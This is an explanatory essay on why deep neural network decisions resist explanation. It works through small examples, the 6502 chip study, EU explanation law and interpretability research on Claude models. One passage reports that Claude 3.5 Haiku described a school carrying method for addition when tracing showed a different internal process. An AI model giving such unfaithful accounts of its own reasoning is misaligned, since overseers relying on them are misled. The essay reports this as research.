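# The limits of explaining deep neural networks: why their decisions resist meaningful explanation

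## How a neural network produces an output, and why explaining it is hard

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a medical scan or a sentence, into an output by doing a very large amount of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that control this arithmetic. It repeatedly adjusts them until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) lists breast cancer diagnosis, earthquake monitoring and screening for anthrax spores among the scientific uses of such networks. Chatbots and coding agents also run on them.

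Researchers often call these networks opaque, or "black boxes", even though anyone with the files can look at every number in them. They are opaque because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how the models learn but not what they learn. If a patient asks why a network flagged a scan, the engineers who built it may have no answer. Some people go further and hold that no meaningful answer is possible. Their argument has several parts, which are hard to understand without some idea of what goes on inside a network.

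### Units, weights and layers

A neural network is built from units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with one further number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87. Their fixed function is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and it turns 0.87 into 0.70. A more common choice today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. With a ReLU, the activation would be 0.87.

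The network would be of little use without this last step. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without the fixed function, a hundred layers could do no more than one.

Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains that the layers in between are called "hidden" because the training examples show what the output should be but not what any middle layer should do. So no one specifies the role of a hidden unit. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. They stay fixed after training, whereas the activations change with each input.

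### The same function as a tree and as a network

Suppose a program has to sort objects that are either red or blue and either cylinders or boxes. It should output 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. Søgaard does this with a decision tree, a nest of if-then tests. The tree tests colour first, then shape. If the object is red, a cylinder gets 1 and a box gets 0, and if it is blue, these outputs are reversed.

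The program output 1 for the red cylinder because of the shape test on its red branch. This test is a decision point, meaning a single identifiable unit or step that determines the program's output.

Now for a network that does the same job. Let x1 be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let x2 be 1 for a box and 0 for a cylinder. The network has two hidden units, h1 and h2, and one output unit:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
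- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2 × h2

The expression "max(0, …)" is the ReLU. The numbers are the ones that both textbooks use for the function "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The four possible objects give these values:

| Object | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cylinder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cylinder | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
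| Blue box | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red box | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network's outputs match the tree's in every row, but it computes them differently. The unit h1 counts how many of the two properties, being red and being a box, the object has. The unit h2 is active only when the object has both. Neither hidden unit represents "one but not both", the property that separates the 1s from the 0s. That distinction appears only when the output unit subtracts twice h2 from h1. No choice of weights would make the hidden layer unnecessary. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest kind cannot compute this function, and according to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the best a purely linear model can do is output 0.5 for all four objects.

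The network also differs from the tree in a way that Jurafsky and Martin point out for the general case. The red cylinder and the blue box produce the same hidden activations, 1 and 0, so the network treats them identically from the hidden layer onwards, while the tree puts them on different branches. The explanation "it was red, and among red things the cylinders get a 1" is therefore true of the tree but not of the network.

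Anyone who has followed the table still understands the small network completely. Søgaard, who tests which properties of a network make it opaque, knows of no small model that is opaque in the way large ones are.

### Where the weights come from

Someone picked the weights above by hand, but in practice gradient descent sets them. The same example shows how it works. Suppose everything is correct except the weight on h2 in the output unit, which is −1 instead of −2. The network still gives the right output for three of the four objects, because h2 is 0 for them. For the red box, it outputs 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0.

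Training needs a measure of how wrong this is, the loss. Here the loss can be the square of the error, which is 1. The next thing to find is the slope (the gradient): how fast the loss would rise if the weight went up a little. For this weight the slope is twice the error times the activation of h2, so 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. It is positive, which means that the weight should go down. The update rule, in the notation of *Math for Deep Learning*, is

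W ← W − η ΔW

where ΔW is the slope and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the length of the step. With η = 0.1 the weight moves from −1 to −1.2, and the red box now comes out as 0.8. Another step takes the weight to −1.36 and the output to 0.64. After enough steps the weight is as close to −2 as anyone could want.

In practice, training adjusts all the parameters together, using a small batch of examples at a time. The slope is harder to find for a weight in an early layer, because a change there passes through every later layer before it reaches the output. The backpropagation algorithm calculates these slopes by starting from the loss and working backwards, multiplying slopes together layer by layer.

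Gradient descent starts from small random weights, and the weights it ends with depend on them. Many different sets of weights also compute the same function. In the example, doubling the two weights that lead into h1 and halving the one that leads out of it would leave every output unchanged. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that gradient descent would usually not find whole numbers as simple as the ones above. Training produces a long list of unlabeled decimals.

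### How large the networks are

The example has nine parameters, including two biases that are 0. Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to its technical report (*Kimi K2*, 2025). A year later, the Kimi team announced the model's successor, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026).

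Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters at a time. It is a "mixture of experts", a network with many parallel blocks, of which only a few (16 out of 896 in this case) take part in any one step. According to Kimi's model card, 104 billion parameters are active for each token, across 93 layers. A person reading one parameter per second without a break would need about 3,300 years to read the parameters used for a single token.

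Developers have a reason to build models this large. *JFinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Japanese financial certification exams, compared scores with parameter counts for nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Larger models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.82, though one model beat several others about twice its size. Developers of closed models mostly don't disclose their parameter counts.

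### Two distinctions

People who ask for an explanation of a network may want either a local or a global one. A local explanation covers one output, for example that the network output 1 for the red cylinder because h1 was 1 and h2 was 0. A global explanation covers the model's whole behaviour, for example that it outputs 1 when the object has exactly one of the two properties. Someone refused a loan by a bank wants a local explanation, while a regulator deciding whether the bank may use the system at all needs something closer to a global one. A single local explanation reveals little about the model's overall behaviour. The explanation for the red cylinder does not show what h2 does, because h2 was inactive.

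The other distinction is between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and plausible if it sounds right to the person who hears it. Suppose someone says the little network checks the colour first and then the shape. This explanation is plausible and predicts the right output for all four objects, but it is not faithful, because the network adds colour and shape together and checks neither before the other.

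Even if the outputs have been right so far, this can matter when an unfamiliar input arrives. Suppose the input is a purple cylinder, and x1 is 0.5 for purple. The tree outputs 0 because purple is not red. In the network, h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 0, so the output is 0.5. Anyone who relied on the plausible story would have predicted the wrong result. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem in full-size networks: two models can agree on every test while one relies on robust features of the input and the other on a brittle shortcut. They also complain that researchers often judge methods of explanation by whether the results seem intuitively right rather than by rigorous testing.

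### The argument against meaningful explanation

The case for saying that a deep network's decisions are beyond meaningful explanation usually turns up in pieces, with different writers stressing different parts of it. ("Decision" here means no more than the output for a given input.) Put together, it has five premises:

1. A person can read all of a network's code and weights without learning the reasons for its outputs.
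2. No single unit or step in the network makes the decision.
3. The training data are too large and too unstructured to serve as reasons.
4. The model changes, so explanations of it go out of date.
5. No explanation of the network is both short enough for a person to take in and faithful.

Therefore, no meaningful explanation of the network's decisions is available.

The premise about code and weights is close to what Søgaard calls inference-opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. The premise about single units generalises the contrast between the tree and the little network, which has no individual test we can point to as we can in the tree. Søgaard quotes a related complaint that networks are opaque "because there is no inherent meaning to the hidden nodes".

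An explanation of a network's output can cite its training data as well as the input. In Søgaard's example, a doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by saying that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer. A network's training examples correspond to those past patients. Kimi K2 was trained on trillions of tokens, and on this premise nobody could pick out the examples that count as the reason for a given answer. Søgaard uses the term training-opacity for a related problem, that experts cannot tell by inspection how the data produced the network's parameters.

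Developers keep training their models after release. Kimi K3's developers trained it further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same 2.8 trillion parameters but scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench*. Someone who had worked out why Kimi K3 gave a certain answer would have to check whether the explanation still held for the newer model.

The premises about code, units and training data each rule out one place where a person might look for reasons, and the premise about change implies that whatever is found will go out of date. Someone might still get at the reasons in another way, by experimenting on the network or asking the model for an explanation. The premise about short and faithful explanations covers these methods too, since it applies to any explanation, wherever it came from. If "meaningful" means "short enough to take in, and faithful", that premise establishes the conclusion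 on its own. If an explanation can be somewhat too long or somewhat unfaithful and still be meaningful (enough to let a customer contest a refused loan, for example), the conclusion does not follow even from all five premises.

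## Why having the code does not give the reasons

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of a neural network's output, and agrees to hand over everything it has. The bank can provide the code that trained the network, the architecture (the plan of its layers and units), the weights, and a trace (a record of every arithmetic operation behind this refusal).

### What the bank can disclose

The computer scientist Edward Lee remarks in *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?* that the algorithms of neural networks are relatively simple, and that other software he has worked on was vastly more complex. A reader of the training code can learn what the developers rewarded. For example, if the loss function counts an unpaid loan as ten times worse than a lost customer, the reader knows why the network turns away so many borderline applicants. But the code does not contain the reasons for refusing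 a particular applicant, because the same code, run on another bank's records, would produce different weights and might approve the same person.

The architecture shows which inputs the network receives and which parts of it can influence which others. For example, a network with no input for nationality cannot have used nationality directly, although a related input, such as place of birth, may have served as a proxy. But the architecture was the same before training, when the weights were random and the outputs were useless, so it cannot explain anything the network learned.

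The weights and the architecture together determine the output for every possible input. Anyone who has both can run the network on any application, or change one entry and see how the output changes. But the weights themselves are hard to interpret. The −2 in the small network for sorting objects had a plain meaning because h2 was active only for red boxes. In a large network, a typical weight is one of billions, and it connects two units that nobody designed for a particular role.

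Lee predicts that if regulators simply demand "algorithmic transparency", banks will give each customer a trace of the computation, a multi-gigabyte file listing all the operations that produced the loan decision. The bank would comply with the badly written rule, but the customer would not understand the decision any better. The file would be even larger for a large language model. Kimi K3 performs roughly one multiplication per token for each of its 104 billion active parameters, so recording only the results, at two bytes each, would take about 208 gigabytes per token.

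An auditor could use a trace to check which inputs and which version of the weights the bank used, and might discover that the bank had entered an old salary. But most customers want to know whether the refusal was justified, and as Lee points out, knowing the operations does not help anyone decide that. Lee, who has written such programs himself, says of a network's decision, "I have no clue about how this decision came about."

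Lee attributes the problem mostly to length, since no human would accept billions of steps as an explanation. But a short trace can also fail to explain a decision. The full trace for the red box in the small network is 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 − 1 = 1, then 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. This works as an explanation because it is short and the reader knows what the numbers stand for: two properties are present, both at once, so the output is 0. If the intermediate numbers stood for nothing the reader could name, an equally short trace would show how the network got 0 without giving a reason for it.

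Lee borrows an analogy from the philosopher John Searle. If everything that happens follows from the laws of physics, then in principle someone could explain the war in Ukraine by the interactions of protons and electrons, but the explanation would be useless. The analogy supports only the premise that a network's code and weights do not give the reasons for its decisions. Historians do explain wars, using states, leaders and interests instead of particles. The analogy cannot settle whether a network could likewise be explained at a level above its arithmetic.

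### Opacity and the three levels of transparency

Philosophers met this problem in computer simulation before deep networks became common. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given their nature as a knower.

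On this definition, opacity is relative to a person at a given time. A process may be opaque to a customer but not to an engineer, or opaque today but not next year. Publishing the weights does not remove opacity, because it depends on what a person knows, not on what they could look up. Nobody lives long enough to read all the parameters of a model like Kimi K3, so if every parameter is relevant, the network is essentially opaque to all humans. But someone who could show that most of the parameters make no difference to the reasons for an output would not need to know those parameters.

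Humphreys' definition also covers many systems besides neural networks. Nobody can survey every step of a weather simulation, but the meteorologists who wrote it know which equations it solves and what each variable stands for, and they can explain a forecast in terms of pressure and moisture. Asking at what level the knowledge is missing helps identify what a neural network lacks by comparison.

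In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the system as a whole follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data.

If a developer discloses everything about a network, other people can understand its code. The program that runs the network is short by the standards of commercial software, and a competent programmer can say what each line does. A trace can also show them what the network computed on a particular run. This record can be useful even to someone who has the code, because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, so the same network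 may occasionally give different outputs on different machines.

The code does not explain the network's decisions at the level of the algorithm. In one sense the algorithm is known, since each layer multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function. But this description fits a network that screens for cancer as well as one that scores loans. A customer who asks what procedure the bank's network follows wants an answer like "it compares the repayments with the income, and then discounts for recent defaults". If the network follows any such procedure, gradient descent produced it without leaving a description of it. The network's developers would have to discover the procedure from working code, whereas the weather modellers knew their procedure before they wrote the code.

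### A chip with every transistor on record

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether a person could discover how a system works from complete records of its activity. They chose a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor from the 1970s, and simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran the Atari games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation gave them a perfect wiring diagram and the state of every transistor at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. No neuroscientist has anything like this for a brain. Jonas and Kording then analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods, as if they did not know how it worked.

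One method was ablation, which means switching off a part to see what changes. The researchers disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games. A neuroscientist with a comparable result might wrongly report having found the *Donkey Kong* transistor. Each transistor does a tiny job, such as helping to add two binary digits, and one game may depend on that job where another does not.

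They also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel that the chip had last sent to the screen, much as researchers compare a neuron's firing with what an animal sees. Some transistors tracked the brightness closely, although their function had no direct connection with it. A statistical method that reduces the whole chip's activity to a few recurring patterns did better, since some of its patterns matched the clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

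None of the methods recovered the organisation that an engineering student would learn. Transistors form logic gates, gates form registers (small stores for numbers) and an arithmetic unit, and the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

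The study of the 6502 microprocessor is good evidence that having a network's code and weights does not amount to having an explanation. The researchers had the chip's equivalent of the weights and the full trace, and even considerable analysis of these did not produce an explanation. The study is poor evidence that no explanation exists, because the 6502 has a compact one that the methods failed to find. However, the chip differs from a network in a way that weakens the case for optimism. People designed the 6502 in layers so that they could build and check it. Nobody designed the inside of a trained network, so a researcher cannot assume that it is organised as tidily.

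### Explaining the training instead of the result

In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Kording and Timothy Lillicrap point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network consists of millions of weights. They propose that the recipe for the network is compact enough for people to understand: the architecture, the training objective, and the learning rule that adjusts the weights. They suspect that the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists would do better to look for the rules of learning and development than to catalogue what individual neurons respond to.

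The recipe does explain why a network improves with training, why it uses any pattern in the data that lowers the loss, and why two networks trained for different objectives produce different outputs for the same applicant. An engineer who wants to build a better network mostly needs explanations of this kind.

The recipe cannot explain why the bank refused a particular customer, because it was the same for every applicant, including those the bank approved. It also leaves open which patterns the network learned to use, why it makes its particular mistakes, and how it will treat an application unlike any it has seen. Many of these answers depend on the training data, which the recipe takes as given. A person who knows the recipe perfectly still faces what Søgaard calls inference-opacity. Lillicrap and Kording in effect concede the premise, since they recommend studying the recipe because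 the finished weights are so hard to understand.

### What European law requires

European Union law now answers Lee's worry about the multi-gigabyte file. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. According to Lee, most legal scholars thought the right to an explanation was unenforceable as written. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), however, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the regulation gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" and set out what would count as one.

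The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for the reasons, the company said only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The score it disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, despite the refusal. A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the company had to disclose to CK. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and other people's scores, so that CK could check the result.

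The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be an adequate explanation for CK, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must instead describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data were used in the decision. It might be acceptable to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result (a counterfactual explanation). The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it, and trade secrecy does not give it a blanket exemption. A company that invokes trade secrecy must show the material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

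The judges therefore agreed that a formula or a trace does not give a person the reasons, but they did not accept that reasons are unavailable. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that only sounds right, and the demand for concision rules out the full computation. The judgment does not show that a large neural network can meet both conditions, and it makes the company using the network responsible for finding out.

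Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, doubt that the ruling helps consumers. A customer cannot make sense of a formula, but an expert working for the customer could, or could at least simplify it mathematically until it made sense. Without the formula, only the company can work out which changes would have altered the score, and it can choose the examples that make its decision look best. Langenbucher and Bauer want a neutral body to inspect the model and produce the explanations. Their objection qualifies the point about traces. Although weights and formulas are poor explanations, outsiders may need them to produce good ones or to check whether the company's are true.

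*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that creditworthiness assessment is among them. It applies to decisions that a human made based on the system's output, such as a loan officer's refusal after consulting a score. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

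The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Shortly before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right to an explanation formally exists already. But under the Omnibus, if a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules start, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) On a plain reading, a private bank that scores applicants with a network today does not yet owe them an explanation under Article 86. For now, a refused customer will usually have to rely on the GDPR.

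### Design records and readable models

Some writers think this concedes too much to the companies. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that calling a system inscrutable shifts attention from the people who built it to the machinery. Those people chose a purpose for the system, made assumptions, and decided that it was good enough to use. They can record all of this in requirements, design documents and tests, as people do in well-run engineering projects. Others can then examine the records even if no one can follow the mechanism. If a company applies a learning algorithm to data without asking what the result should capture, Kroll regards the obscurity as a choice, and the use of an inadequate system as malpractice.

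CK's case supports this to some extent. The obstacles were a claim of trade secrecy and an unexplained discrepancy between the score CK received and the assessment behind the refusal. Nothing in the judgment suggests that deep learning was an obstacle. Decent records might have explained the discrepancy without anyone having to interpret a model's weights.

However, Kroll disagrees with the premise less than the paper's title suggests. Kroll grants that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, but holds that understanding them often matters less than people think. The design records explain why the bank considered the network fit to decide on loans, but not why the network refused this applicant. Kroll is sceptical of an individual right to explanation anyway, partly because explanations given to one person at a time do not reveal whether a system treats whole groups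 unfairly.

Kroll gives the example of a credit model that might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a careful reviewer should reject the model. The reviewer can see the problem in the documentation if "quality of clothing" is a listed input. But if the network receives a video of the applicant instead, the code and records may not mention clothes at all, and the reviewer would have to experiment, for instance by showing the network the same person in different outfits. Kroll recommends such experiments, which are a way to find the reasons but go well beyond reading the code.

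Grandinetti (2026) argues that looking at the code dispels much of the mystery, using linear regression and decision trees as examples. A linear regression multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so a reader can see that each missed payment lowers the score by, say, 12 points. In a decision tree, the reader can follow the tests down to the outcome. Grandinetti's point is fair for models like these, which lenders have long used, and it is a good reason not to call every automated decision a black box. But even here, the reasons are in the fitted coefficients and tests, not in the code that fitted them. A reader can understand these reasons because each number applies directly to a named input, such as income or missed payments. In a deep network, only the weights in the first layer apply directly to named inputs.

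## Whether a network decides in any one place

In a decision tree, anyone can point to the test that settled the output. The argument against meaningful explanation relies on the premise that no single unit or step in a deep network makes the decision. This premise could be false, and even if it is true, people might still be able to explain a network without finding such a place.

The claim that a network doesn't decide in any one place is literally false, because every network has an output layer and nothing after that layer can change the result. In the small network for sorting objects, the last step is the output unit subtracting twice h2 from h1. But the output unit does this for every object, so pointing to it doesn't explain why the red cylinder got a 1. Like the tree's shape test, a useful decision point would have to stand for something a person can name and make the difference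 for the object in question.

### How a concept spreads over many units

The obvious place to look for a decision is a unit that stands for a relevant concept, such as "missed payments". Units like this exist. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected language networks by hand and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many other units respond to several unrelated things.

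Neural networks rely heavily on distributed representations. A network encodes a concept as a pattern over many units, and each unit also helps encode other concepts, much as the letter c helps spell both "cat" and "circuit" without meaning anything on its own. As Barez and colleagues recount, Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers discussed this idea in 1986, and Hinton showed the same year that networks can learn such representations.

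Sharing units lets a network represent more features than it has units. (A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a last digit.) Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a network has only two units in which to record three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about sport, and whether it contains a date. The two units can take negative values, as many of the values inside a language model can. Each feature gets its own pattern:

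- French: unit 1 = 1, unit 2 = 0
- Sport: unit 1 = −0.5, unit 2 = 0.87
- Date: unit 1 = −0.5, unit 2 = −0.87

On a sheet of graph paper, these are three arrows of equal length, each 120 degrees from the next. If a text has several of the features, the network adds their patterns together. To check for a feature, a later unit multiplies the two values by that feature's pattern, adds up the products and applies a ReLU. For a text about sport, the check for sport gives 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The check for French gives −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. With rounding, the results are:

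| Present in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Check for French | Check for sport | Check for date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sport | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and sport | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the later units recover it perfectly. When two are present, they recover both at half strength. When all three are present, the patterns cancel out, and the result is the same as for a text with none of the features. Superposition therefore works well only if most features are absent most of the time. That is a reasonable assumption about language, since few sentences are about any particular topic, such as sport. A real network also has thousands of units, which leave room for many more patterns with less interference.

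Now suppose a researcher looks for the sport unit. Unit 1 is −0.5 for both sport and dates. If the researcher ablates unit 2 by setting it to 0, the check for French still works, but texts about sport and texts with dates both produce the values (−0.5, 0). The ablation has removed the difference between the two concepts rather than either concept itself.

So the premise is broadly right about units, but it may not be right about features. The sport pattern is a single identifiable thing even though no single unit contains it, and a step that depends on the pattern could be a decision point.

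### Why removing a part often changes little

Researchers can search for a step that makes the decision by ablation, which means removing parts of the network. If a removed part makes the decision, the output should change. In practice the output often changes much less than expected, but that doesn't prove the part had no role.

Language models contain attention layers, which bring in information from earlier words in the text, as well as ordinary layers of units. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in a language model while it was recalling facts, and found that another layer then compensated. They were surprised to see this even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups. They also found that late ordinary layers lower the score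 of whichever next word is most likely. This would cushion the effect of an ablation, because these layers would lower the leading word's score by less if the ablation had already reduced it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studies smaller parts, the individual heads that make up an attention layer. Suppose a head directly adds 2 points to the score of the right word. If a researcher replaces its output with what it produced for some unrelated text, the score should fall by about 2. If it falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up 1.5 points. The study measured this in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of text, and found some self-repair for many heads. The effect held across model families and sizes. It even occurred for some heads in the last layer, which have no attention or ordinary layer after them to compensate.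 But the repair was imperfect, so ablating a head usually still changes the score somewhat.

These results make ablation a poor test of the premise. If removing a part barely changes the output, that is only weak evidence that the part did nothing, and a large change is only weak evidence that the part made the decision. The study of the 6502 microprocessor illustrated the second problem when it found single transistors that were necessary for *Donkey Kong*. Redundancy also gives the premise some direct support, because if either of two parts would have been enough to produce the output, it is hard to say that the decision happened in one of them.

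### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a detailed account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, a computation with no obvious decision point. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, traced how features influence one another, and tested the result by changing features in the model itself.

The model uses two pathways in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other pathway works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The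 pathways combine towards the end of the network to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers checked this by suppressing groups of features. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the last-digit pathway shut down, the estimate of the size stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which is the result of keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The account therefore predicts well which pathway an intervention will damage, but predicts the exact answer less well.

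The model needs the lookup step for a mathematical reason. A unit's total for a pair of numbers is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, plus the bias. Suppose a unit were active, with a total above 0, for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four amounts, so together they come to the same figure as the first two totals, and at least one of them must be above 0. The unit would then also be active for a sum of 4 or a sum of 6. So no unit working directly from the two numbers can be active for every pair that makes 5 and no other pair. The small network needed its hidden layer for a similar reason.

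The same lookup feature is active in places that don't look like arithmetic. One is a table of astronomical measurements, in which an observation period starts at minute 6, lasts about 39 minutes and should end at minute 45. Another is a citation of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

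The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the standard school method, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when the researchers traced the model's answer to this version of the question, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately. Anyone who relied on the model's account would have looked for a carrying step and missed both pathways.

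Neither pathway settles the answer alone. The size estimate fits any number in the low nineties, and the last digit fits 5, 15, 25 and so on. Almost none of the features represent the full answer until the last layers, where the situation is much like that at the output unit in the small network. So the network doesn't decide in any one place, yet two or three sentences can explain how it reaches its answer. That explanation is simplified, because the researchers grouped the features by hand and left out many that play a minor role, but these omissions have little to do with the lack of a single decision point.

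### A small set of shared representations

More recent work suggests that some processing in language models is more centralised than this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude models have a small set of internal representations that the models can report on and reason with, while much more of their processing is automatic. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this to the brain, where most activity, such as adjusting posture, happens without the person having access to it.

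The researchers found these representations with a method they call the Jacobian lens. It uses slopes, as gradient descent does, but for another purpose. Take the activations at some middle layer and change one of them slightly. The change passes through the later layers and alters the activations at the last layer, which determine the model's next word. The lens is a table of these slopes for a given layer:

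J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_layer)

Here h_layer is the list of activations at the chosen layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer, for the current word or any later one. The average covers a thousand different texts because in any one text a representation might happen to push the model towards some word, and averaging leaves the general tendency. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then applying the model's usual final step, gives a ranked list of words that these activations tend to make the model output.

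The lens assigns each word in the model's vocabulary a pattern of activation at each layer. The researchers call the combinations of a few such patterns the J-space. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped only the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this, such a swap produced the answer that matched the new word 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

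The J-space has a large effect on what the model does, although it accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in a layer's activations (roughly, of how much the activations differ from case to case). Typically about 25 of its word patterns are active at once. The researchers built a representation of each unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger remainder. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space patterns fixed, so that the remainder could not act through them, the success rate of swapping it fell to 6 per cent.

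They then ablated the J-space as a whole. At every word, across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active word patterns, except for words the model was likely to say next, since removing these would have blocked the answer. The strongest version of this ablation reduced the model's accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Translation, summaries and sonnets also suffered, and the ablated Sonnet 4.5 did worse on them than an intact Haiku 4.5. But the model still classified the sentiment of a text, picked out answers from a passage and handled multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Mathematical word problems came in between. The model did much better when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in the J-space.

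An experiment with Spanish texts shows the division most clearly. The researchers swapped the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it was still using the fact that the text was Spanish, by some route that the swap did not affect.

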